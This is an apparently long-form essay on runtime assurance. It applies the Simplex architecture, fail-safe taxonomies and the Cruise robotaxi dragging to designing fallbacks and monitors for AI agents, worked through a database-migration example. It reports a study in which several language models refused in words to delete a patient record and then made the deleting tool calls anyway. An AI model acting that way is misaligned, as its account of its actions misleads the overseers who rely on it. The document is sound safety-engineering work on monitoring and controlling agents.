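# Safe fallbacks for general-purpose AI agents under runtime assurance

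## What the Simplex architecture requires of a fallback

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a system safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified runs it. A monitor watches the system, and if the controller is about to cause harm, a simpler component overrides it. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft, cars, spacecraft, robot arms and walking robots.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens its tutorial on runtime assurance with a case in which the unverified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert turned at nearly nine times the force of gravity and passed out, and the turn became a dive. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third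 call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried since the autumn of 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, and the student survived.

On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. While the pilot flies, the software keeps computing the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now. When that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain, the manoeuvre begins, and it ends once the aircraft will clear the ground. Auto GCAS works without a model of what the pilot is trying to do. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits of the method. Because the proof of safety makes no assumption about the primary controller, it holds for a human, a neural network or a new software version, and nobody has to repeat it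 when the controller changes. However, safety then depends on the component that takes over. Engineers know what that component should do when an aircraft is close to the ground, but it is much less clear what it should do when an AI agent is moving a company's files or writing to its customers.

### The parts of Simplex

Simplex is the form of runtime assurance in which a switch transfers control from one complete controller to another. The primary controller normally acts, and it is capable and can be as complex as needed. The baseline controller is the fallback, which can do less but which engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the state of the plant (the system being controlled, such as a chemical reactor or a car), and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the plant.

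The primary controller proposes an action, and the monitor predicts the state that the action would produce. If the baseline controller could keep the system safe starting from that state, the system executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the baseline controller's action instead. This test doesn't require judging whether the proposed action is a good one, which is often impossible. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a command of unknown correctness is still safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the margin that the baseline controller can handle.

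A Simplex system may use the primary controller's command only if the baseline controller will still be able to keep the system safe afterwards. In practice, this rule needs a buffer, which *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) illustrates with a model car on a walled track. The baseline controller must keep the car at least 0.5 metres from the wall, while the primary controller may drive only when the car is at least 0.75 metres away. The 0.25-metre difference equals the maximum error in the software's estimate of the car's position.

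Designers must also decide when to return control to the primary controller. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has cleared. Others wait until the plant reaches a set configuration or a person has looked at the problem.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, originally intended the architecture to make software upgrades safe in factories and defence systems that had to keep running, a purpose that had little to do with autonomy. They describe a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield but could not get it installed. It needed only a simple change to the control code, but the technician who wrote that code had left, the last attempt to modify it had taken the whole process down, and the line manager did not want another.

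The standard protection against failures at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha and colleagues point out that voting makes upgrades pointless or dangerous, a problem they called the upgrade paradox. If a minority of the computers gets the new version, the majority outvotes it and nothing improves. If the majority gets it and it has a bug, the system fails. Instead of comparing outputs, they checked the behaviour of the plant against a set of constraints, and a new controller kept control as long as the plant stayed within them. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart has to keep balanced, and invited members of the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

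### Where the fallback still works

Hobbs and colleagues formally define what a fallback has to achieve. The state x of a system is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Each safety requirement is an inequality φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 that rules out one kind of failure. For two aircraft in formation, φ might be the distance between them minus 30 metres. The states that satisfy every inequality make up the constraint set. All other states form the failure set, which the system must never enter.

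A system in the constraint set may still be unable to stay there. For example, a wingman just over 30 metres from the lead aircraft and closing fast satisfies the requirement but is about to break it, whatever anyone does. The safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. In symbols, if x(t₀) is in the set, then x(t) is in the set for every t ≥ t₀. When that controller is the fallback, the safe set is the recoverable region, the states from which the fallback, if it takes over now, keeps the world out of the failure set. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the system's actuators, so no fallback can keep the system in the constraint set if it starts outside the kernel.

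A car heading straight for a wall shows how these sets differ. Suppose its maximum deceleration is 1 unit. From speed v, the car needs a distance of at least v²/2 to stop, so at distance d from the wall, the fallback "brake as hard as possible" works only if v² ≤ 2d. At d = 8, a car with speed 4 needs exactly 8 and stops at the wall. A car with speed 5 needs 12.5, so it hits the wall at speed 3. Yet at d = 8 both cars are in the constraint set, because neither has touched anything.

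Full braking is the best that any controller can do here, so its safe set is also the viability kernel. A weaker fallback has a smaller safe set. If it brakes at half strength, the condition becomes v² ≤ d, and the highest safe speed at d = 8 falls from 4 to about 2.8. A car moving at speed 4 from that distance would now hit the wall. If the fallback only cuts the engine and lets the car roll without friction, it is safe only for a car that is already standing still or moving away. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that safety is a property of a system together with its controller, and is undefined without one. A claim that a state is safe must therefore specify which fallback would take over.

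The switch must therefore come at the edge of the recoverable region, which may lie well inside the edge of the constraint set. In slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares switching at the edge of the constraint set to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. The slides also describe how control engineers find the recoverable region when a system is close to linear, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never rises while the baseline controller is running. The states below a given level of that quantity form an ellipsoid that the system cannot leave, and a standard optimisation method finds the largest such ellipsoid inside the constraints. Where no precise model of the plant exists, as is typical in chemical processing, engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

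Delay shrinks the region further. If the car keeps its speed for half a unit of time before the brakes engage, the condition becomes v/2 + v²/2 ≤ d, and at d = 8 the highest safe speed drops from 4 to about 3.5.

### What the guarantee needs

The Simplex guarantee rests on a proof by induction. The system starts inside the recoverable region. At each step, either the primary controller's action keeps it there or the fallback acts, and the fallback never takes it out of the region. The system therefore always stays in the region, whatever the primary controller does. This proof holds only if the fallback is available at every moment, has been verified, and is safe from every state in a region that the monitor can recognise.

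A fallback's availability depends largely on isolation and speed. Sha's list of properties that engineers have to verify includes protection (faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component) and timeliness (the simple component runs within its deadlines). In the 1995 design, the component that holds the fallback also handles all communication between the application software and the rest of the system, so that it can lock that software in a safe state. Even Auto GCAS is unavailable during landings and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and after a subsystem it relies on fails. But the designers wrote these exceptions down in advance, and the system warns the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre.

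Verification is feasible because the baseline controller is simple, and Sha counts a component as simple if it has a formal proof or a long record behind it. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that goes back to the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller can fly it. (In a variant of Simplex the monitor checks each proposed recovery at run time, and nobody has to verify the component that proposes it.)

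Engineers are most likely to take for granted the premise that the system can recognise the region. Sha and colleagues assume that the plant's states are observable and controllable. Crenshaw warns that Simplex protects only the properties that the monitor can observe, and only against faults that a developer has thought of. A broken sensor would have brought the pendulum down. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the outer layer around controllers that use foundation models, the large general-purpose neural networks behind current AI systems. They add that some properties that engineers can verify at the design stage cannot be monitored, because they depend on hidden states, future behaviour or computations too slow to finish in time.

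A monitor can also be too cautious. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot remarked that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To find out how late the system could intervene, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground from various angles and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds, so a manoeuvre that begins with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance. The recoverable region has to be large enough for the primary controller to do its work inside it, so a fallback that is safe from only a few states is useless even though it satisfies the proof.

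### Why the baseline controller may be worse

The baseline controller does not have to perform the task well. Sha and colleagues call two components analytically redundant if both satisfy a given set of requirements, even though their outputs differ. An oxygen mask is analytically redundant to an airliner's pressurised air system in the sense that either will keep the passengers alive, although the mask is unsuitable for routine use. Simplex is practical because a crude controller can be verified even when an excellent one is too difficult to verify. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, a safe hover, an abort mode and driving at restricted speed as examples of what a baseline controller might do.

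How much of the task can still be completed after the fallback acts depends on which requirements were declared critical. In Sha's sorting example, the whole task can be. An unverified fast program rearranges a list through a small verified component, which prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a verified bubble sort sorts the list more slowly. The roll and pull of Auto GCAS keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground but does nothing to advance the training flight, which can continue only if a conscious pilot takes over again. Simplex guarantees safety, but only some fallbacks also allow task recovery, which means being able to finish the original task after the fallback has acted.

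### An agent moving a database

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and describes the tools it can use, for example to run a command, query a database or send an email. The model requests the use of a tool by writing a tool call. The program executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model outputs a message that the task is complete.

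Consider an agent whose job is to move a shop's customer database while orders keep arriving. Its plan has five steps:

1. Back up the old database.
2. Copy the records to the new database.
3. Direct new orders to the new database.
4. Email the customers.
5. Delete the old database and the backup.

Failure means a lost order or a false notice to a customer. In Simplex terms, the agent is the primary controller, and the plant is the shop's data and what its customers have read.

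Part of the architecture carries over easily to AI agents. The program that runs the loop can hold every tool call until a monitor approves it, so the switch has an obvious place, and approval does not require knowing how the model works. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller's proposals take effect only while the safety conditions hold. However, their agenda concerns physical systems, where a fallback can brake or hover. For an open-ended agent, most of the requirements on the fallback remain unmet.

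An agent can use up its own fallbacks by doing its task normally. Step 5 deletes the backup because the task calls for it, which removes any fallback that needed the backup, whereas a pilot cannot use up the pull-up manoeuvre by flying. An agent with permission to delete databases may well have permission to delete other things that a fallback relies on, which is the kind of interference that Sha's protection requirement rules out. Events also continue while a tool call is held, since customers keep placing orders.

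A general-purpose agent also has no single recovery manoeuvre that engineers can verify. Aircraft dives differ from one another in a few numbers, such as speed, altitude and bank angle, so engineers can analyse one recovery in advance and use it for all of them. An agent may move a database one day and prepare a tax return the next, and no fixed sequence of tool calls is safe for both. An engineer could write and verify a script that completes or undoes a particular migration, but an organisation that could do this for every task would have little need for a general agent.

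The region from which a fallback works is just as hard to define, and the difficulty starts with the failure set. Lost orders are easy enough to define, since an order that a customer placed either still exists in some database or does not. Whether an email is false depends on what its words mean and on facts outside the email. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open-ended, and give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice.

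Even lost orders have their equivalent of the car with speed 5. Suppose that twelve orders arrive after the agent has copied the records in step 2 and before it redirects new orders in step 3. They are in neither the backup nor the new database. Up to step 5 no order is lost, and a fallback that compared the two databases could still carry the twelve across. Step 5 destroys the only copy. The tool call itself looks harmless, a request to delete a database exactly as planned, and a monitor that inspects nothing else will let it through. (Computing the whole recoverable region for an agent is harder again than catching one such case.)

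Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of safety-critical AI prove, relative to an explicit model of the world, that the system meets a safety specification. If observations at run time show the world model to be wrong, the AI may have to be switched off, which can itself be dangerous if, for example, the AI is controlling a moving car. They therefore argue that the system should have a trustworthy backup, "appropriate for its domain of use", that can bring it to a safe state.

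This requirement is right, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not say what a safe state is when the system is not a vehicle, from which states the backup must be able to reach it, or whether anyone can finish the task afterwards. Of the eight applications they sketch, only the self-driving car has a backup, which must meet a more restricted specification under weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The other seven include medical diagnosis, household robots and the management of computing centres. A car's backup has an obvious aim, to stop the car somewhere safe. The paper gives no comparable aim for an agent interrupted halfway through moving a database that is still receiving orders.

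## Fail-safe, fail-operational and minimal risk condition

Car engineers have terms for how a system responds when part of it fails, and for the condition in which a vehicle ends a trip it cannot finish. These terms may help to state what an interrupted AI agent should aim for, but engineers do not use them consistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature and reports that many papers on automated driving use "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" without defining them. Where "fail-operational" is defined, it sometimes means that a system keeps working in full after a fault, and sometimes only that enough of it keeps working to bring it to a safe stop.

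### Four responses to a fault

Stolte and colleagues base their definitions on the safe state, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" implies that people accept risk up to some threshold. For a combination of faults f, o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The definitions also compare the performance still available, pₐ(f), with the nominal performance, pₙₒₘ, that engineers expect of the system without faults.

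| Response to f | Safe state? | Function continues? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, at nominal performance or better | o(f) = 1 and pₐ(f) ≥ pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, below nominal performance | o(f) = 1 and pₐ(f) < pₙₒₘ |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | o(f) = 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either | o(f) = −1 |

A railway air brake is fail-safe for a leak. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so when a pipe bursts, the brakes come on and the train stops. A car engine's limp-home mode is fail-degraded because it lets the driver continue at reduced speed after a fault. An aircraft just above the runway cannot stop, so some automatic landing systems are fail-operational for the loss of one channel and complete the landing with the channels that remain. The same system would be fail-unsafe if every channel failed in fog too thick for the pilot to see the runway.

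As the landing system shows, each label holds only for a particular combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single combination the engineers have not covered invalidates a label for the whole system. Calling an agent fail-safe therefore conveys little unless the developer also names the faults the label covers.

The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with a car in which two electric motors turn the steering rack on commands from a computer. When motor A develops a certain fault, it switches to a state in which it exerts no force. Motor A is fail-safe because it stops doing its job without causing damage. Whether the car can still steer depends on motor B. Suppose the steering needs 10 units of torque. If motor B can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply only 6, and the car can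 still drive safely with 6, the steering is fail-degraded. If 6 is too little to drive safely, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A responded as designed.

### The minimal risk condition

When a self-driving car cannot finish its trip, its designers want it to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that come from the limits of a design rather than from a fault, defines it more loosely as a vehicle state meant to reduce the risk of harm when the vehicle cannot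 complete a trip. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that leads to this condition, such as pulling over to the side of the road.

Both definitions require only that the risk be lower, not that it fall below the threshold that people accept. Stolte and colleagues therefore conclude that a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition without being in a safe state. The draft of ISO 21448 equates the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while ISO/TR 4804 defines them separately. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls the minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement" and notes that J3016 explicitly leaves safety outside its scope.

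Brettin and some of his co-authors had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that braking in a straight line can be unsafe. The car ends up stopped and stable, but the vehicle behind may hit it. Brettin and colleagues therefore argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre". It may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre.

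The sources also differ on who brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. J3016 names the user or the driving system, ISO/TR 4804 names the driving system, and ISO 21448 does not name anyone. Some designs use a separate system. The choice matters because whoever performs the manoeuvre must still be able to do so after the failure. A driver does not depend on the software but may be inattentive, and a robotaxi has no driver. The driving system has the best information about the surroundings, but it may be the part that failed.

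A separate system avoids that problem only if it is independent enough. Stolte and colleagues describe Safe Halt, an emergency stop system from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While controlling the car, the main driving software also outputs an emergency path to a suitable stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point. A separate set of sensors and software checks that path for obstacles. If the main software can no longer keep the car safe, Safe Halt drives the car along the path and adjusts its speed to avoid a collision. This makes the car as a whole fail-safe even though its main software is fail-unsafe.

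However, Safe Halt lacks the full isolation that Simplex requires. It sets its own speed but gets its path and stopping place from the software it replaces. Stolte and colleagues also assume, in a footnote, that somebody has proved the stopping place to be a safe state, and acknowledge that such a proof needs further research.

Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle should operate only where a dedicated system could still bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition. The restriction addresses cases such as a remote operator guiding a car through roadworks that its driving system cannot handle. If the connection fails, neither the operator nor the driving system can bring the car to a proper stop. The restriction is close to the switching rule of Simplex.

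### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent in a filing with its California regulator.

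The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane struck her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman, who reconstructed the timeline from the two reports, estimates that this stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The taxi then drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her, and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

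Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to move a car out of active traffic after an event such as a collision. Exponent found that the collision detection software wrongly registered an impact on the side of the car, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane and could have stayed where it was, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

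Cruise's software could respond cautiously without recognising her as a pedestrian, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Its error was about where she was. Staying still and pulling over are safe from different starting states, and with a person under the car, any movement could only add to her injuries. The software chose between these two fallbacks based on its estimate of the impact, so even a perfectly verified pull-over would have dragged her.

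At 3.8 seconds, her body was resisting the taxi's motion enough to trigger the traction control. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software registered this as a malfunction and began to stop the car. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise had ranked such malfunctions in five degraded states. From mildest to most severe, the car finishes its shift, completes the current trip under tighter limits, pulls over at the side of the road, slows to a stop under a secondary driving system, or stops quickly in its lane. The scale resembles the range from fail-operational to fail-safe, and it ranks a car by how well it can still drive. It has no state for a car that can drive normally but must not move. Cruise relied on the collision detection software to identify that case, and the software got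 it wrong.

The taxi was not in a degraded state before the collision, and Koopman reports that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Stolte and colleagues assume in their definitions that a system without faults is sufficiently specified and can always maintain a safe state. They leave design limits, which ISO 21448 covers, to future work. Apart from the error in the map, those limits caused the dragging. An AI agent's mistakes are also likely to come mostly from design limits. When an agent misreads an instruction or sends a false notice, typically nothing has broken, so a monitor that responds only to faults will not react.

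In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as software that might try to pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed still. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also recommends a short wait for remote staff. When a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

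However, Koopman also suggests that Cruise might have designed the car to move so soon because the company had been intensely criticized for taxis that repeatedly stopped in the road and blocked traffic. A stopped car can obstruct an ambulance or cause a crash, so always staying put would not be a safe rule either.

### What the stopped car corresponds to

A parked car is a good minimal risk condition mainly because it stays parked without further control. Its hazard lights also let other drivers see it and go around it. An agent is even easier to stop than a car, because the program that runs its loop can stop executing tool calls. But stopping the agent is like switching off a car's driving computer, which does not make the car safe if it is still moving at 60 mph. Stolte and colleagues cite Kopetz, who writes on real-time systems, for the principle that a safe state is a condition of the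 controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. For the agent moving a shop's database, the controlled object is the shop's data and what its customers have read.

A minimal risk condition for an agent could therefore be a state of the outside world that stays acceptable for a known length of time without further action by the agent. The time limit is necessary because much of what agents work on keeps changing. If an agent stops while drafting a report, the draft stays as it is and the reader waits. An agent preparing a tax return can stop for weeks, but not past the filing deadline.

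An agent that runs a live service has much less time. Suppose it keeps a shop's website up by restarting failed processes and adding servers when traffic grows. After the agent stops, the website runs only until the next failure or the next rush of customers. The service may then merely get slower if an engineer is on call to take over, but otherwise it goes down. The agent is in the position of motor A, and the shop learns nothing from the label "fail-safe" until somebody has checked whether there is a motor B.

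Whether an agent can safely stop can also change during a single task. Once the migration agent has copied the records, it can pause for days while the old database keeps taking orders. If it pauses just after redirecting new orders, somebody needs to find the twelve stranded orders soon, because customers are waiting for their goods.

The accepted risk is harder to carry over to agents because the automotive threshold concerns a different kind of harm. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and excludes damage to property or reputation. By that definition, an agent that deleted every customer record would have done no harm. Brettin and colleagues avoid the term "safe condition" because what counts as safe may depend on the audience and on society. An organisation that deploys an agent can reasonably decide how much of its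 own money and data to risk. It has a weaker claim to decide this for its customers, who may act on a false notice and have never agreed to the risk. A minimal risk condition for agents therefore needs a threshold for each group that may bear the loss, and the deploying organisation should not set these thresholds alone.

### Safe halts in published agent architectures

Several recent agent designs include a safe halt, but they describe what the agent does much more precisely than the state it leaves everything else in.

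*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives the example of an agent that diagnoses electrical problems in a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When a vehicle reports overheating, the agent retrieves temperature data and runs a simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a limit, a supervisor component authorises a reversible command that reduces the vehicle's power. If any check fails, for example because data are missing or the evidence conflicts, the supervisor triggers a safe halt: "no actuation, a concise explanation, and immediate escalation to a human".

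Nowaczyk's halt reliably prevents the agent from making things worse but does nothing about the heat, so whether the vehicle is in a safe state depends on how hot it is, whether it is moving and how soon the human responds. The design sets no deadline for that response. Nowaczyk also lists more general defaults for cases of high uncertainty: monitor only, reduce power only, or escalate. For an overheating vehicle, reducing power lowers the risk but monitoring does not. The supervisor would have to choose between these defaults when the data are missing or contradictory, which is the kind of situation in which Cruise's software made its wrong choice.

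*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) proposes a supervision layer that ends the agent's run with a hard abort. The study tested seven language models on four tasks, with three tools for reading files, writing files and running code. When the task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", four of the seven refused in words and then made tool calls anyway. In other runs, models repeated the same call without making progress. The proposed layer compares each tool call with what the agent has declared, keeps its own record of what has been executed, and aborts if it finds a contradiction or a loop.

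The evidence for the layer is thin. Yu and colleagues applied its detection rules only to logs of the runs in which models had refused and then acted, not to a live agent. They found that the rules would have flagged the unsafe call every time before anything changed. The study was small, and the models it used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available.

Yu and colleagues compare their layer to Simplex, but Simplex transfers control to a verified controller, whereas a hard abort leaves no controller in charge. This was harmless in the logged runs because an abort before the first change leaves every file as it was. In the database migration, most of the tool calls are legitimate changes, and an abort at the fourth step would come after the first three had taken effect. Yu and colleagues do not specify what state the abort should leave behind. In a task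 that changed nothing, one agent correctly calculated an average profit and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. An abort would have ended the loop, but they do not explain whether the user would have received the answer.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent framework for evaluating agents in companies, calls for several fallbacks rather than a single halt. When authority is missing or sources conflict, the system should refuse the action, isolate it, pass it to a human, narrow it, or mark the result as having no effect. The evaluator then checks that the company can prove the action was under control before it took effect. For instance, an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the required approval exists.

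Holding back a payment usually does little harm, because the money stays where it is. Sure applies the same rule to an agent that has found a way to fix an IT incident by restarting a production system. The restart must wait until the company has checked how much else it could affect. If the system is already failing, customers are without service during that wait, so refusing to act is not automatically the cautious option. The company would need to know how long the outage can last before it does more damage than a badly judged restart, and Sure's list of outcomes does not include that limit.

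## Which world states count as recoverable

To choose between stopping an agent and letting it restart a failing system, a company needs to know which choice still works from the system's present state. For the car approaching a wall, the test was v² ≤ 2d. A shop's database has no speed or braking distance, but if its relevant states form a finite list, a computer can find the recoverable region by elimination.

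### Finding the region by elimination

The computation starts with a list of every state outside the failure set. It removes each state where every action available to the fallback could lead to a state off the list. Removing a state can make others unsafe because they may lead to it, so the computation repeats until a full pass removes nothing. The remaining states are the recoverable region.

In symbols, let X₀ be the set of states outside the failure set, and let

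Xᵢ₊₁ = {s in Xᵢ : in s, the fallback has an action whose possible outcomes are all in Xᵢ}.

The region is the first Xᵢ that equals Xᵢ₊₁. If the fallback may choose any action the system's controls allow, the same computation gives the viability kernel.

Computer scientists study this as a game in which one player chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the outcomes. The player wins by staying out of the failure set forever, whatever the opponent does. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) presents the standard algorithm, which removes the states from which the opponent can force a failure in at most as many passes as there are states, and a refined version that examines each possible transition only once. According to *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), the opponent can force a failure within i steps from any state removed by pass i.

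### Two fallbacks for the database

Running the computation on the database migration requires a more precise failure set. Suppose an order counts as lost if no copy remains, or if the staff have not processed it within three days. The staff see only the database that currently receives new orders. The email in step 4 tells customers that the shop has moved to a new system, and it counts as a false notice if that stops being true. The twelve orders that arrive between steps 2 and 3 are the first since the backup.

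In the first fallback, halting, the agent makes no more tool calls and nobody steps in. In the second, restoring, a script overwrites the old database with the backup, directs new orders to the restored database and discards the new one.

If the agent halts just after step 3, the twelve orders remain stranded in the old database. With time counted in days, the first pass removes the state in which the orders have already waited two days, because one more day of halting is a failure. The second pass removes the state in which they have waited one day, because it leads to the state just removed. The third pass removes the state in which the agent has only just redirected new orders, and the fourth changes nothing. Restoring takes effect immediately, so a single pass removes every state in which the backup is missing or lacks an order.

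| State of the shop | Halting | Restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Safe | No backup exists |
| After step 1, no new orders | Safe | Safe |
| During step 2, after the agent has deleted unprocessed orders from the old database by mistake | Fails on the third day | Safe |
| After step 2, no new orders | Safe | Safe |
| After step 2, twelve new orders in the old database | Safe | Loses the twelve |
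| After step 3, twelve orders stranded | Fails on the third day | Loses the twelve and all later orders |
| After step 4, twelve orders stranded | Fails on the third day | Loses the same orders and makes the email false |
| After step 5, no orders stranded | Safe | No backup exists |

Neither fallback's recoverable region contains the other's. Restoring repairs a mistaken deletion that halting leaves in place, but it would also erase twelve orders that halting keeps. Once those orders are stranded in the old database, neither fallback works. A monitor with only these two fallbacks must therefore refuse step 3 while the old database holds an order that the new one lacks, even though redirecting orders destroys nothing. The agent would have to copy the missing orders to the new database before trying again.

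A script that copied the missing orders across would be a third fallback and would make the states after steps 3 and 4 recoverable. The monitor could then allow step 3, but it would have to hold step 5 until the script had run, because step 5 removes the last way to go back.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DART* that when an agent fails partway through a task, restoring a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) can leave finished work depending on "an upstream history that no longer exists". Their software looks for a restore point that keeps such work valid, and blocks the restore if there is none.

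Having several fallbacks also helps in robotics. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that switches between verified controllers, because each one covers states that the others do not. The paper also notes that overestimating the region a controller covers makes the system unsafe, while underestimating it makes the fallback take over earlier than it needs to.

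### Counting the barriers before a mishap

The region shows whether a fallback still works, but not how close the agent is to causing harm. Sha and colleagues proposed a measure of that in their 1995 report. They divide the states of a plant into operational states, which the application needs to run correctly, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. When states are continuous, the safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state, like the distance to the edge of a cliff. When states are discrete, it is the fewest hazardous states the system must pass through on the way. A child-proof medicine cap adds one such state, because a child has to push the cap down before it will turn.

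Before step 1, the migration has a safety margin of zero, since a single call to delete the old database would lose every order. The backup raises the margin to one, because the agent would now have to delete both the database and the backup. When the twelve new orders arrive, the margin falls back to zero without any action by the agent, because only the old database holds them.

Sha and colleagues also allow each hazardous state to be weighted by how strong a barrier it is. A backup that the agent can delete only with a second person's approval would count for more than one it can delete alone. However, the margin does not depend on the fallback. If the agent deletes unprocessed orders by mistake, the resulting state is hazardous whatever the fallback is, but whether the shop can recover depends on whether the fallback restores the orders or halts the agent.

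### Listing the states and their outcomes

The table was easy to fill in because the example came with a short list of states, a known set of outcomes and an agreed definition of failure. Baheri and Wei (2026) carried out a probabilistic version of the computation for language-model agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, and they state explicitly what it requires.

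In this method, an engineer chooses a few yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and each combination of answers is a state. Logs of earlier runs show how often each type of tool call led from one state to another. The method assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the logs and computes an upper limit on the chance that an agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of calls. A filter then forbids enough calls in particular states to bring this limit down to an acceptable level. As in Simplex, the limit holds for any agent behind the filter.

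The chosen facts have to include everything that affects what happens next. Otherwise, situations that need different treatment become the same state. For example, a list that records only the last completed step gives the same state after step 2 whether or not new orders have arrived. If the logs come from nights when nobody ordered anything, the computation will classify restoring as safe, and the restore will then erase the twelve orders.

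Baheri and Wei can find some of these gaps by testing whether the next state in the logs depends on earlier history. When they left out whether the agent had obtained confirmation, the test found such dependence in four of the seven combinations of state and action that had enough data. But passing the test does not prove the list is complete. They can also allow for some remaining dependence, up to a tolerance η, by adding Tη/2 to the risk limit for a task of T calls. With η = 0.02, this adds 10 percentage points over 10 calls, but over 200 calls it adds 200 points, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

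The number of states is also a problem for open-ended work, since twenty yes/no facts give about a million states and forty give about a trillion. Choosing the facts is even harder, because nobody can list in advance what will matter in an unforeseen task.

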